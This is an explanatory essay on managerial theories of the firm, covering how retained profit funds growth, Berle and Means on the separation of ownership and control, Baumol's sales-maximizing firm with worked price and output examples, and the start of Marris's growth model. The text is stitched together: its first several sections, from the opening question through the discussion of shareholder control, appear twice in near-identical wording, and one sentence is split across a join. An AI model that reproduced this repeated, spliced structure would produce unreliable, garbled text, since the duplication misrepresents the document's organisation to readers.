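# Managerial theories of firms that maximize growth instead of profit

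## What does it mean for a firm to put growth before profit?

Managerial theories of the firm describe large companies that salaried managers run on behalf of many scattered shareholders. Economists developed most of these theories in the 1950s and 1960s. They share the idea that such managers may expand a company beyond the point that is best for its owners. William Baumol modelled a firm that maximizes sales, *A Model of the "Managerial" Enterprise* (Marris, 1963) modelled one that maximizes growth, and Edith Penrose studied how management itself limits the pace of expansion. *The theory of growth in a corporate economy* (Odagiri, 1981) summarizes the older textbook theory, which assumed an all-knowing manager whose interests matched the owners' exactly. In a managerial firm, by contrast, managers rather than owners decide policy and can pursue their own aims.

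"Growth before profit" is hard to define because growth costs money, and much of that money comes from profit. So it helps to begin with the accounts.

### How a company pays for growth

In law, a corporation is an artificial person, separate from the people who put money into it. According to Morck (2008), in *corporations*, the first business corporations pooled the savings of many people for ventures that none of them could afford alone. Each investor received shares, which give their holder a claim on profit, the money left after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes.

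Managers can pay profit out as dividends, or they can keep it in the company as retained earnings and spend it on shops, machines or software. Owners therefore earn their return partly in cash and partly through a higher share price, if the managers spend the retained money well. (Companies also buy back their own shares, which is another way of handing cash to owners.)

A bakery chain with $100 million of capital and a yearly profit of $12 million has a profit rate, p, of 12%. If the managers pay out half the profit and retain the other $6 million for new shops, the chain's capital grows by 6%, to $106 million. At the same profit rate, the chain earns $12.72 million the next year, the managers retain $6.36 million, and capital grows by 6% again.

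The general rule takes one line of algebra. Write K for capital, so that profit is p × K. The managers retain a share r of it, the retention ratio, and add r × p × K to the capital. Dividing that addition by K gives the growth rate, g:

**g = r × p**

Even managers who care only about growth need profit to pay for it. They cannot retain more than the whole profit, so a 12% profit rate caps growth at 12% a year. If the profit rate falls to 8%, they have to retain three quarters of the profit to keep growing at 6%.

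Finance courses teach nearly the same formula under the name "sustainable growth rate". Drake's *Sustainable growth* calculates it as the return on the owners' capital times the share of earnings retained. This version allows for debt, provided that the company keeps the same mix of debt and owners' capital. The formula also assumes a steady profit rate. Lecture slides by Aswath Damodaran of New York University show how much a change in that rate can affect growth. If a company earning 12% on $1,000 invests another $100 at the same return, its profit grows by 10%. If the return on all its capital also rises to 13% that year, profit grows by 19%. Growth falls back once the return settles.

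To grow faster than retained profit allows, managers need outside money. They can sell new shares, which leaves existing owners with a smaller fraction of the company, or they can borrow. According to teaching notes from Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU, 2016), many firms are reluctant to issue shares, and debt brings a risk of bankruptcy. McNutt, in *The Classic Marris Model*, adds that managers have personal reasons to fear heavy borrowing, and leaves new shares out of the basic model as a minor source of money. For these reasons, the theories often start from a firm that funds its growth from its own profits.

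### Four aims that are easy to confuse

If the managers of the bakery chain care only about this year's profit, they will stop training bakers, cut advertising and open no shop that loses money in its first months. These choices will raise profit this year but reduce it in later years.

Value maximization means choosing the policy that gives the firm its highest market value, the amount investors would pay today for everything the company will ever pay out. Investors value a future dollar less than a present one, so they discount future payouts. The discount rate, i, is the yearly return that owners require for holding the shares. When economists say that a firm maximizes profit over many periods, they mean that it maximizes value, which often requires a lower profit this year.

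Under sales maximization, managers choose price and output for the highest revenue, subject to a minimum acceptable profit. The chain would cut the price of bread as long as the extra customers raised total revenue, even if profit fell. Under growth maximization, managers seek the fastest sustainable growth of the firm's capital or sales, subject to financing and their own job security. These two goals can also conflict, because a price cut that maximizes this year's revenue leaves less profit to retain, and by the growth identity that slows expansion unless the firm raises outside money.

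A manager who puts growth before profit may be giving up this year's profit to make the company more valuable, which owners should welcome. The managerial theories are about managers who instead accept a less valuable company so that it can grow faster.

### Where growth preference begins

Growth adds value only when new capital earns more than investors require. In *How much is growth worth?*, Damodaran (2012) values a company that earns $10 million a year in operating income after tax and whose investors require a 10% return. If the company doesn't grow and pays out all its income, it is worth $10 million ÷ 0.10, or $100 million. If it grows by 3% a year, its value is the yearly payout divided by the difference between the 10% investors require and the 3% growth rate. The payout depends on how much the managers must reinvest to achieve that growth. The first two rows below are Damodaran's,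 and the third applies the same arithmetic to a poor investment.

| Return on new capital | Share of income reinvested for 3% growth | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | $114.3 million |
| 10% | 30% | $100 million |
| 8% | 37.5% | $89.3 million |

The growth rate is the same in all three rows, but owners gain $14 million from it in the first and lose almost $11 million in the last.

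A high retention ratio is therefore weak evidence on its own that a firm puts growth before profit. If a company can earn 20% on new capital while its owners can earn 10% elsewhere, a dollar kept in the company for ten years becomes about $6.19, against $2.59 outside. The owners should want it to pay no dividend for those ten years. Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* recounts a related, more general result. Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani's 1958 theorem holds that a firm's value does not depend on how it is financed, and in 1961 they argued much the same about dividends. Their results assume idealized markets, but in real markets too, what managers do with the money generally matters more to owners than whether it is paid out as a dividend first.

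Losses are just as ambiguous. Suppose the bakery chain starts a frozen-bread business that will lose $20 million a year for five years and then earn $40 million a year indefinitely. The whole chain will run at a loss for those five years and will need outside money to survive. At a 10% discount rate, the losses cost about $76 million in today's money and the later profits are worth about $248 million. A firm that maximizes value would start the business, assuming the forecast is right.

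A profitable company can still be putting growth before profit, so the return that matters is the return on additional capital. Suppose the chain instead puts $10 million of its profit into shops in bad locations, where the money earns 6%. The new shops bring in $600,000 a year, which investors who require 10% value at $6 million, so the owners lose $4 million. Yet the chain's overall profit rate is still about 11.5%, above what investors require, because the old shops' higher returns raise the average.

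A firm puts growth before profit when it expands beyond the point where further expansion lowers its value. McNutt states this in terms of the valuation ratio, v, which is the firm's stock market value divided by the value of its assets. Retaining more profit at first raises v, because shareholders are glad to trade some dividends now for larger ones later. Past a certain point, they are giving up more current dividends than they want to, and v falls. Managers with a growth preference knowingly retain more profit than the amount that maximizes v.

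It is hard to show that a firm knowingly gave up value for growth. Nobody can observe what the same company would have been worth under a slower plan, and a manager who sincerely overrates a project makes the same investment as one who just wants a bigger company. Poor returns are common. Damodaran (2011), in *growth part 3 value of growth*, calculated that about a third of American companies earned less than their cost of capital in 2007, a good year for most companies. Growth would destroy value at these companies if new investments did no better than old ones. But the calculation uses each company's average return on all its capital in a single year, so that third includes young, unlucky and badly run firms as well as any that were expanding for their managers' sake.

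### Why shareholders struggle to stop it

A preference for growth matters only if managers can act on it. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made the classic argument that they can in their 1932 book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. Means (1931) had laid out the core of the argument a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. He compared a company's shareholders to a child who owns a business while a guardian has the power to run it. In a corporation, that power belongs in practice to whoever can choose the board of directors.

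Means then classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929 by who controlled them. He used the label "management control" for companies in which no person or small group held enough stock to dominate. These made up 44% of the companies and held 58% of their combined wealth. Groups owning half or more of the stock controlled only 11%. Most of the rest had a large minority shareholder, or someone who kept control through a legal device such as non-voting stock.

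At the Pennsylvania Railroad, the most extreme case, the largest shareholder was an employees' savings association with 0.34% of the stock, and the twenty largest shareholders together held 2.7%. Such shareholders could vote in person, with almost no effect, abstain, or sign a proxy giving their votes to a committee appointed by the existing management. The managers could therefore in effect choose their own successors.

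Shareholders could revolt, but doing so was expensive. If replacing the railroad's managers had added $10 million to its value, the largest shareholder would have gained $34,000 while paying for the whole campaign, unless others agreed to share the bill. Means describes a successful fight in 1929, when John D. Rockefeller Jr. removed the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana. Rockefeller began with 14.5% of the votes and the most famous name in the industry, canvassed the shareholders and hired eminent lawyers, yet days before the election both sides were reportedly claiming a majority. Odagiri argues that takeovers, in which a buyer acquires the company and replaces its managers, are also costly when ownership is widely spread, and that this cost gives managers room to pursue their own goals.

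The 1932 book probably overstated how far managers had taken control of large companies. Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, notes that only 88 of the 200 companies counted as management-controlled, and only 21 of those on direct evidence. In 1940 a government inquiry with better data found that just 61 of the top 200 had no center of ownership control. The book's description fits the postwar decades much better. Using 1963 data, the economist Robert Larner classed 75% of the 500 largest American companies as management-controlled. The description often fits badly outside the United States. Cheffins cites a study of listed companies in 85 countries in which the largest shareholder held 31.5% on average in 2012.

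Scholars disagree about whether the separation of ownership and control still fits America. Institutions such as pension and mutual funds now hold most shares, and the legal scholars Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon wrote in 2013 that the premise of dispersed ownership "is now wrong." Cheffins disagrees because institutions could act together against managers but mostly don't, and index funds, which compete on low costs, have little reason to try. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, concede that ownership patterns have always varied but keep the separation as a reference point. That seems right to me as a matter of degree, because concentrated votes make it easier to challenge managers than it was in 1929, though someone still has to start the challenge.

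### The rise and decline of managerialism

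## What does it mean for a firm to put growth before profit?

Managerial theories of the firm are economic theories about large companies that salaried managers run on behalf of many scattered shareholders. Economists developed most of them in the 1950s and 1960s. The theories share the idea that such managers may expand a company beyond the point that is best for its owners. William Baumol modelled a firm that maximizes sales, and Edith Penrose studied how management itself limits the pace of expansion. *A Model of the "Managerial" Enterprise* (Marris, 1963) models a firm that maximizes growth. *The theory of growth in a corporate economy* (Odagiri, 1981) summarizes the older textbook theory, which assumed an all-knowing manager whose interests matched the owners' exactly. In a managerial firm, the managers rather than the owners decide policy and can pursue their own aims.

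"Growth before profit" is hard to define, because growth costs money and much of that money comes from profit.

### How a company pays for growth

In law, a corporation is an artificial person, separate from its investors. According to Morck's *corporations* (2008), the first business corporations pooled the savings of many people for ventures that none of them could afford alone. Each investor received shares, which give their holders a claim on profit, the money left after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes.

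Managers can pay profit out as dividends, or they can keep it in the company as retained earnings and spend it on shops, machines or software. Owners therefore earn their return partly in cash and partly through a higher share price, if the managers spend the retained money well. (Companies also buy back their own shares, which is another way of handing cash to owners.)

A bakery chain with $100 million of capital and a yearly profit of $12 million has a profit rate, p, of 12%. If its managers pay out half the profit and retain the other $6 million for new shops, the chain's capital grows by 6%, to $106 million. At the same profit rate, the chain earns $12.72 million the next year, the managers retain $6.36 million, and capital grows by 6% again.

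The general rule takes one line of algebra. Write K for capital, so that profit is p × K. The managers retain a share r of it, the retention ratio, and add r × p × K to the capital. Dividing that addition by K gives the growth rate, g:

g = r × p

Even managers who care only about growth need profit to pay for it. They cannot retain more than the whole profit, so a 12% profit rate caps growth at 12% a year. If the profit rate falls to 8%, they have to retain three quarters of the profit to keep growing at 6%.

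Finance courses teach nearly the same formula under the name "sustainable growth rate". Drake's *Sustainable growth* calculates it as the return on the owners' capital times the share of earnings the company retains. This version allows for debt, as long as the company keeps the same mix of debt and owners' capital. The formula also assumes a steady profit rate. Lecture slides by Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, show how much a change in that rate can matter. If a company earning 12% on $1,000 invests another $100 at the same return, its profit grows by 10%. If the return on all its capital also rises to 13% that year, profit grows by 19%. Growth falls back once the return settles.

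To grow faster than retained profit allows, managers need outside money. They can borrow or sell new shares, which leaves existing owners with a smaller fraction of the company. According to teaching notes from Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU, 2016), many firms are reluctant to issue shares, and debt brings a risk of bankruptcy. McNutt adds in *The Classic Marris Model* that managers have personal reasons to fear heavy borrowing, and leaves new shares out of the basic model as a minor source of money. For these reasons, the theories often start with a firm that funds its growth from its own profits.

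### Four aims that are easy to confuse

If the managers of the bakery chain cared only about one-year profit, they would stop training bakers, cut advertising and avoid opening any shop that would lose money in its first months. This year's accounts would look excellent, but profit would be lower in later years.

Value maximization means choosing the policy that gives the firm its highest market value, the amount investors would pay today for all its future payouts. Investors value a future dollar less than a present one, so they discount future payouts at a rate i, the yearly return that owners require for holding the shares. When economists say that a firm maximizes profit over many periods, they mean value maximization, which often requires a lower profit this year.

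Under sales maximization, managers choose price and output for the highest revenue, subject to a minimum acceptable profit. The chain would cut the price of bread as long as the extra customers brought in more revenue than the lower price lost, even if serving them reduced profit. Under growth maximization, managers seek the fastest sustainable growth of the firm's capital or sales that financing and their own job security allow. Maximizing sales can conflict with this goal, because a price cut that brings this year's revenue to its peak leaves less profit to retain. By the growth identity, that slows expansion unless outside money replaces the lost profit.

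A manager who puts growth before profit may be giving up this year's profit to make the company more valuable, which owners should welcome. The managerial theories are about managers who accept a less valuable company for the sake of growth.

### Where growth preference begins

Growth adds value only when new capital earns more than investors require. Damodaran (2012), in *How much is growth worth?*, uses the example of a company with $10 million of yearly after-tax operating income and investors who require a 10% return. If the company never grows and pays everything out, it is worth $10 million ÷ 0.10, or $100 million. If it grows by 3% a year, its value is the yearly payout divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. The payout depends on how much the managers must reinvest to grow at that rate. Damodaran gives the figures for returns of 15% and 10% on new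 capital; the row for 8% applies the same arithmetic to a return below what investors require.

| Return on new capital | Share of income reinvested for 3% growth | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | $114.3 million |
| 10% | 30% | $100 million |
| 8% | 37.5% | $89.3 million |

The company grows equally fast in every row. At a 15% return its owners gain $14 million from the growth, and at 8% they lose almost $11 million.

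This is why a high retention ratio reveals little on its own. If a company can earn 20% on new capital while its owners can earn 10% elsewhere, a dollar kept inside the company for ten years becomes about $6.19, against $2.59 outside. The owners should want no dividend for those ten years. Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani made a related, more general point. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood*, their 1958 theorem holds that a firm's value does not depend on how it raises its money, and in 1961 they argued much the same about dividends. The results assume idealized markets, but even in real ones, what managers do with the money matters more to owners than whether it is paid out as a dividend first.

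Losses are just as ambiguous. Suppose the bakery chain starts a frozen-bread business that will lose $20 million a year for five years and then earn $40 million a year indefinitely. The whole chain will run at a loss for those five years and will need outside money to get through them. At a 10% discount rate, the present value of the losses is about $76 million and that of the later profits is about $248 million, so a firm that maximizes its value would start the business, assuming the forecast is right.

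A high overall profit rate doesn't clear a company of suspicion either, because what matters is the return on the additional capital. Suppose the chain instead puts $10 million of its profit into shops in bad locations, where the money earns 6%. Investors who require 10% value the resulting $600,000 a year at $6 million, so owners have given up $10 million for shops worth $6 million. Yet the chain's overall profit rate is still about 11.5%, above what investors require, because the older shops earn more.

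Growth preference begins where further expansion lowers the firm's value. McNutt states this in terms of the valuation ratio, v, which is the firm's stock market value divided by the value of its assets. Retaining more profit at first raises v, because shareholders are glad to give up some dividends now for larger ones later. Past a certain point, they are giving up more current dividends than they want to, and v falls. Managers with a growth preference knowingly retain more profit than the amount that maximizes v.

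It is hard to tell whether a firm is knowingly giving up value to grow. Nobody can observe what the same company would have been worth under a slower plan, and a manager who sincerely overrates a project makes the same investment as one who just wants a bigger company. Damodaran (2011), in *growth part 3 value of growth*, calculated that about a third of American companies earned less than their cost of capital in 2007, a good year for most companies. Growth would destroy value at these companies if their new investments did no better than their old ones. But the figure is based on the average return on all of a company's capital in a single year, so it includes young, unlucky and badly run firms along with any that were expanding for their managers' sake.

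### Why shareholders struggle to stop it

A preference for growth matters only if managers can act on it. The classic argument that they can comes from *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. Means (1931) had already laid out its core in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. He began with a child who owns a business that a guardian runs, so the child has the interest in the business while the guardian has the power over it. In a corporation, whoever can choose the board of directors holds the power for practical purposes.

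Means then classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929. He counted a company as management-controlled if no person or small group held enough stock to dominate it. Such companies made up 44% of the 200 and held 58% of their combined wealth. Groups owning half or more of the stock controlled only 11% of the companies. Most of the others had a large minority shareholder, or someone who kept control through a legal device such as non-voting stock.

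At the Pennsylvania Railroad, the most extreme case, the largest shareholder was an employees' savings association with 0.34% of the stock. The twenty largest shareholders together held 2.7%. Such shareholders could abstain, vote in person with almost no effect, or sign a proxy handing their votes to a committee. The existing managers appointed that committee, so they could in effect choose their own successors.

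Shareholders could revolt, but doing so was expensive. If replacing the railroad's managers had added $10 million to its value, the largest shareholder would have gained only $34,000 while paying for the whole campaign, unless others agreed to share the bill. Means describes how John D. Rockefeller Jr. removed the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana in 1929, but only after canvassing the shareholders at considerable expense and hiring eminent lawyers. Rockefeller had started with 14.5% of the votes and enormous prestige, yet four days before the election both sides were reportedly claiming a majority. Odagiri argues that takeovers, in which a buyer acquires the company and can replace its managers, are also costly when ownership is diffuse, and that this cost gives managers room to pursue their own goals.

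The 1932 book probably overstated how many large companies were controlled by their managers. Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, notes that only 88 of its 200 companies counted as management-controlled, and only 21 of those on direct evidence. In 1940, a government inquiry with better data found that just 61 of the top 200 had no center of ownership control. The book's description fits the postwar decades much better. Using 1963 data, the economist Robert Larner classified 75% of the 500 largest American companies as management-controlled. The description often fits badly outside the United States. Cheffins cites a study of listed companies in 85 countries in which the largest shareholder held 31.5% on average in 2012.

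Scholars disagree about whether Berle and Means's account still fits America. Institutions such as pension and mutual funds now hold most shares, and the legal scholars Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon wrote in 2013 that the premise of dispersed ownership "is now wrong." Cheffins disagrees because institutions could act together against managers but mostly don't, and index funds, which compete on simplicity and low costs, have little reason to try. In *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, Cheffins and Bank (2009) concede that ownership patterns have always varied but keep the separation of ownership and control as a reference point. Concentrated votes do make a shareholder revolt easier than it was in 1929, but someone still has to start one.

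### The rise and decline of managerialism

The theories appeared when managers seemed to have the most freedom. After the Second World War, many large American companies had few serious rivals and earned enough to pay for their own expansion. Park's *From Managers to Markets* cites estimates that companies drew 64% of their funds from internal sources between 1946 and 1953, and 73% between 1954 and 1963, though the economist John Lintner denied at the time that reliance on internal money had increased. Managers who could fund their plans internally did not have to defend them to investors. If neither shareholders nor capital markets forced managers to maximize value, economists needed another explanation of how managers would behave.

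Many commentators of the period concluded from the same facts that professional managers were trustees who should balance the interests of shareholders, employees, customers and the public, a doctrine known as managerialism. Xerox, which then had a monopoly on plain-paper copiers, gave money to the United Nations, and its chief executive spent more of a *New Yorker* interview on corporate responsibility than on copiers. Baumol and Marris agreed that managers were free to pursue goals other than profit, but expected them to use that freedom to make their firms larger.

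From the 1970s on, shareholder value displaced managerialism as the official aim. Park reviews the usual explanations. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers' social responsibility was to make as much money as possible within society's basic rules. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described managers as shareholders' agents who might put their own interests first. Hostile takeovers followed in the 1980s, and performance-based pay grew in the 1990s. Park gives more weight to earnings forecasts. Once investors valued companies by projected earnings, managers looked incompetent if they missed a projection and uncommitted if they offered a modest one. This pressure did not discourage growth itself, since investors rewarded ambitious growth projections that came true.

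In 1997 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, called the duty to shareholders "paramount". In 2019, 184 chief executives signed a new statement that promised commitment to all stakeholders. Park doubts that a new statement of purpose can change much while investors keep judging managers by their forecasts, but thinks some companies escape that pressure. Investors wait longer for profits from companies with strong market power, and some companies have two classes of shares, which leaves public shareholders practically unable to replace the managers.

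## How does a firm that maximizes sales set its price and output?

Baumol published one of the earliest mathematical models of a firm whose managers want something other than profit. They seek as much revenue as possible while keeping profit above a minimum. Maximizing revenue differs from maximizing units sold because a firm can usually sell more units by cutting its price, but past some point further cuts reduce revenue.

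Baumol offered the model only as an approximate description of some American companies of the time, based on his own "rather spotty observation" (*On the Theory of Oligopoly*, 1958, reprinted 1972). These companies were oligopolists, firms with only a few rivals. Baumol left out how they react to one another, such as rivals backing off from a firm that pays its managers by sales.

### Why managers might put sales first

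*The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)* (Chirat, 2020) summarizes the reasons Baumol gave for firms to pursue sales in his 1959 book, *Business Behavior, Value and Growth*. When sales decline, a company loses market power, and its customers, retailers and suppliers of capital start to turn away. Managers also personally want a larger company because size, unlike higher profit, directly affects their pay and the range of activities they control.

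The fear of decline is a weak reason to give up profit. If customers and lenders desert a shrinking firm, its future profits suffer too, so managers who cared only about the firm's market value would also protect its sales. Managers' personal rewards, by contrast, could push sales past the point that suits the owners, but this depends on whether pay rises with the firm's size.

The profit minimum seems to have come out of an argument with the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. In a 1957 article, Galbraith argued that oligopolists prefer stable prices, so they don't take all the profit they could when demand rises, but can take it later by raising prices after a wage increase. He used this to explain why prices had risen in industries such as steel even though supply exceeded demand.

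On January 6, 1958, Baumol sent Galbraith a draft that discussed the article at length. Baumol agreed that oligopolists do not normally maximize profit, but objected that a preference for stable prices cannot explain why prices are at a particular level. He proposed instead that managers maximize sales. Galbraith replied on January 13 that the draft involved "a major contradiction", because Baumol had firms aiming for sales when they set prices but for profit when they invested.

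Four days later, Baumol conceded that "sales and profits cannot both be more important than the other" and proposed that firms maximize sales revenue as long as profit does not fall below a minimum. He published the model in this form that August. Chirat argues that the letters largely explain how Baumol framed it. The dates are consistent with this, but the preface to Baumol's book does not mention the correspondence, and the draft that Galbraith criticized already contained the idea of maximizing sales.

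### A worked example

Suppose a company can sell Q thousand units a year at a price of P = 100 − Q dollars, so each extra thousand units lowers the price by a dollar. Its overhead, the costs that stay the same however much it produces, is $200,000 a year. Each unit costs another $20 to make. In thousands of dollars:

revenue = (100 − Q) × Q

profit = (100 − Q) × Q − (200 + 20Q) = 80Q − Q² − 200

Profit is highest at 40,000 units, where the company charges $60, takes in $2.4 million and earns $1.4 million. Revenue is highest at 50,000 units and a price of $50, where the company takes in $2.5 million but earns only $1.3 million.

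Now suppose the managers want as much revenue as possible but need a profit of at least $1.35 million. They cannot go all the way to 50,000 units, so they expand until profit has fallen exactly to the floor:

80Q − Q² − 200 = 1,350, which gives Q = 40 + √50 ≈ 47.1

The sales-maximizing firm sells about 47,100 units at about $52.90 each. It earns $50,000 less profit than a profit-maximizing firm, but about $91,000 more revenue.

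The two firms stop expanding at different levels of marginal revenue, which is the price of one more unit minus what the firm loses by lowering the price of all the others. In the example, marginal revenue equals 100 − 2Q. The profit maximizer expands until marginal revenue falls to $20, the cost of making another unit. The sales maximizer continues until marginal revenue is only about $5.86, so it loses about $14 on the last unit it sells.

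The result depends heavily on the profit floor, which the model takes as given. Galbraith later suggested that managers might have such a floor because low earnings or losses expose them to outside interference, while more profit above a certain level adds little to their independence.

### What happens when overhead rises

Suppose the company's rent goes up by $40,000 a year. The profit maximizer earns $40,000 less but keeps the same price and output. The extra rent affects neither marginal revenue nor the cost of making another unit, so selling 40,000 units at $60 still earns the most profit.

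The sales maximizer was already at its profit floor, so it has to make up the $40,000 by cutting some of the sales on which it was losing money. The new condition is 80Q − Q² − 240 = 1,350, which gives an output of about 43,200 and a price of about $56.80.

| | Output (thousands) | Price | Revenue ($ thousands) | Profit ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximizer, before | 40 | $60 | 2,400 | 1,400 |
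| Profit maximizer, after | 40 | $60 | 2,400 | 1,360 |
| Sales maximizer, before | 47.1 | $52.9 | 2,491 | 1,350 |
| Sales maximizer, after | 43.2 | $56.8 | 2,453 | 1,350 |

An increase in overhead, such as higher rent or a fixed yearly tax, changes the sales maximizer's price but not the profit maximizer's. This is the model's most distinctive prediction, because most other changes move both firms in the same direction. If each unit cost $21 to make instead of $20, for example, the profit maximizer would raise its price to $60.50 and the sales maximizer to about $57.30. The sales maximizer's increase is much larger, but an economist would need to know a lot about a company's demand and costs to tell which kind of firm it was.

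Baumol explained that a firm that does not maximize profit has a "reserve of unclaimed profits" to draw on when its costs rise. This resembles Galbraith's unclaimed profit, but Chirat points out that Galbraith's firm gives up little when it finally raises its price, whereas Baumol's firm loses sales, which its managers want most. Baumol therefore expected wage increases and restrictive economic policy to do oligopolists more harm than Galbraith expected.

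The reserve in the example is $50,000, the gap between the highest possible profit and the floor. If overhead rose by exactly that much, the sales maximizer would have to charge $60, as a profit maximizer would. If overhead rose further, no price would meet the floor. Competition that pushes the highest possible profit down to the floor also forces the firm to maximize profit, which is why Baumol's model needs firms with some market power.

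The prediction also fails if the profit floor is too low to constrain the managers. Managers who required only $1.2 million in profit would sell 50,000 units at $50 and earn $100,000 more than they required. They could pay the higher rent without changing their price.

### Advertising complicates the answer

Baumol answered this last problem with advertising. Price cuts eventually reduce revenue, but he assumed that more advertising always increases it, though by less and less. Managers who want more revenue therefore keep advertising until profit falls to the required minimum. *Production theory with profit‐constrained revenue‐maximization* develops a general version of Baumol's theory and finds it analogous to the standard theory of how consumers spend. In this analogy, profit above the minimum is a budget that managers can spend on lower prices or advertising.

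Economists then disagreed about how the firm would combine the two. In 1964, R. L. Sandmeyer published a version in which price, output and advertising could all change, but an additional unit cost nothing to produce. Such a firm always sells the quantity at which revenue peaks for its level of advertising. Haveman and De Bartolo (1968), in *The Revenue Maximization Oligopoly Model*, showed that this no longer holds once production has a cost. (De Bartolo was a senior at Grinnell College at the time.)

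The numbers above show why. At 50,000 units, cutting output by a thousand reduces revenue by only $1,000 but saves $20,000 in production costs. The managers can then spend $19,000 more on advertising without reducing profit. If that advertising brings in more than $1,000, revenue ends up higher than before the cut. Haveman and De Bartolo found that the sales maximizer produces less, advertises more, charges a higher price and earns more revenue than Sandmeyer's firm.

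C. J. Hawkins argued in 1970 that a sales maximizer that advertises might produce more than a profit maximizer, less, or the same amount, depending on how customers respond to advertising compared with price cuts. Suppose the company in the example can run an image campaign for $880,000 a year, which makes customers willing to pay P = 160 − 2Q. The most profit it can make with the campaign is $1.37 million, so a profit maximizer turns the campaign down and keeps selling 40,000 units at $60. Managers who maximize sales need only $1.35 million in profit, so they buy the campaign. They sell about 38,200 units at about $83.7 and take in almost $3.2 million. In this case, the sales maximizer charges a higher price and produces less than the profit maximizer.

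Advertising can reverse the effect of overhead on price. If rent goes up by $40,000, the company can no longer afford the campaign and still meet its profit floor. The managers drop the campaign and go back to selling 43,200 units at $56.80, so higher overhead leads to a lower price. The sales maximizer still reacts to overhead, unlike the profit maximizer, but its price may rise or fall.

### Why the theory is hard to test

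Economists soon tested the hypothesis against company data. Hall (1967) made an early attempt in *Sales revenue maximization*, and Waverman (1968) followed with a note in the same journal. In 1974 Harold Demsetz tried an econometric test meant to challenge both Baumol and Galbraith. Hirschey and Pappas (1981), in *Regulatory and Life Cycle Influences on Managerial Incentives*, still described an important controversy between profit maximization and rival theories, including Baumol's.

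Sales maximizers are hard to tell from profit maximizers partly because large differences in behavior can produce small differences in profit. Without advertising, the sales maximizer in the example sells 18% more than the profit maximizer, but its profit is less than 4% lower. Profit changes slowly near its peak, so managers can expand well past the most profitable output before profit falls much. Ordinary differences between companies in luck, skill and bookkeeping could easily hide a gap of that size.

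Nobody outside the company can see the profit floor, either. In the example, any price from $50 to $60 is consistent with sales maximization under some floor, and a price of $55 would imply a floor of $1.375 million. Managers who maximize value could also set a low price to build a customer base for later.

A test based on overhead avoids some of these problems, but other kinds of firm also raise prices when overhead rises, such as those that add a fixed markup to average cost. Galbraith had been arguing since 1936 that average cost matters more than marginal cost in how large companies set prices. Overhead also rarely changes alone, because companies tend to take on bigger offices and more staff when they expect demand to grow.

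A firm that kept its price the same when its rent rose would not refute the broader theory either. Brown and Revankar (1971), in *A GENERALIZED THEORY OF THE FIRM*, modelled firms that value both profit and revenue. In the simplest case, managers always value an extra dollar of revenue at a fixed multiple of a dollar of profit. If that multiple is about 2.4, they choose the same 47,100 units as the sales maximizer in the example. But they keep price and output the same when rent rises, because rent does not change how much profit they must give up to gain another dollar of revenue. The prediction that overhead affects price and output therefore depends more on the fixed profit floor than on the managers' liking for sales.

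Clarke (1984), in *A Note on Revenue‐Maximising Oligopoly*, looked at a whole market and showed that additional competitors push the price up when firms maximize revenue in Baumol's way, whereas they normally push it down when firms maximize profit. This may be because every new firm brings its own overhead and its own profit floor, so customers have to cover more of both. A price rise after new firms enter could have another cause, though, because firms usually enter markets where demand is rising, and rising demand can also raise prices.

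### From the level of sales to their growth

The 1958 model covers a single period, so it leaves out the growth that retained profit could finance. Its managers spend any profit above the floor on increasing current sales.

Baumol later found the single-period model inadequate. *On the Theory of Expansion of the Firm* (1962, reprinted 1972) begins with the observation that executives seem preoccupied with growth. Baumol thought their main concern was "how rapidly to grow" rather than the size at which their companies should finally settle. In the new model, managers maximize the growth rate of sales revenue. Profit changes from a fixed constraint into what Baumol called an "instrumental variable", a means of paying for expansion.

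A low price can reduce later sales because it leaves less profit to reinvest. Suppose the company in the worked example has $14 million of capital, retains half its profit and has a market that grows in step with its capital. If it charges $60, it earns 10% on its capital and grows by 5% a year. If it charges $52.9, it starts with almost 4% more revenue but grows by only about 4.8% a year. Sales at the higher price catch up after about 22 years and then stay ahead.

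Managers who want growth may therefore charge the same price as managers who want profit, at least when a lower price would not increase future demand. Their conflict with owners is then over how much profit to retain and how much to spend on expansion, rather than over price.

The example also assumes that customers will keep buying more as the company adds capital. In practice, a company that wants to grow quickly has to find new customers and products, and the cost of finding them can reduce the profit that pays for growth.

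## How does Marris's growth-maximizing firm choose its growth rate?

A company that wants to keep growing has to find new customers and pay for the capacity to serve them. Marris built a model around these two tasks in the 1963 article and developed it in a 1964 book, *The Economic Theory of 'Managerial' Capitalism*. The managers in the model want the fastest growth rate their company can sustain. But faster growth eventually lowers the profit rate, which leaves less money to pay for growth.

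### What the managers want

Cleasby (1982), in *Economic Theory and Merger Behaviour*, summarizes why Marris chose growth as the managers' aim. Managers want salary, power and status, which all tend to rise with the size of the company. Marris also assumed that managers seldom move between companies, so the surest way to run a bigger firm is to enlarge their current one.

Managers also want to keep their jobs, which they could lose if the firm went bankrupt or was taken over. Koutsoyiannis (1975), in *Marris's Model of the Managerial Enterprise*, attributes the firm's financial limits to this desire for job security. The skills of the existing management team set a separate limit on growth.

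In Baumol's first model, managers choose the current year's price and output. Marris has them choose a growth rate and keep it constant, along with the profit rate, the retention ratio and the share of debt. This drastic simplification reduces a long series of decisions to one number, g.

### Finding customers eventually lowers the profit rate

A firm cannot grow indefinitely by selling more of the same products, because each new group of customers wants them less than the last. To keep growing, it has to create new products, enter markets it previously ignored, or merge with other firms (Marris, 1964, *'Demand'*). Marris called the first two methods growth by diversification and concentrated on them, because mergers are often just a way around the organizational limits on diversifying.

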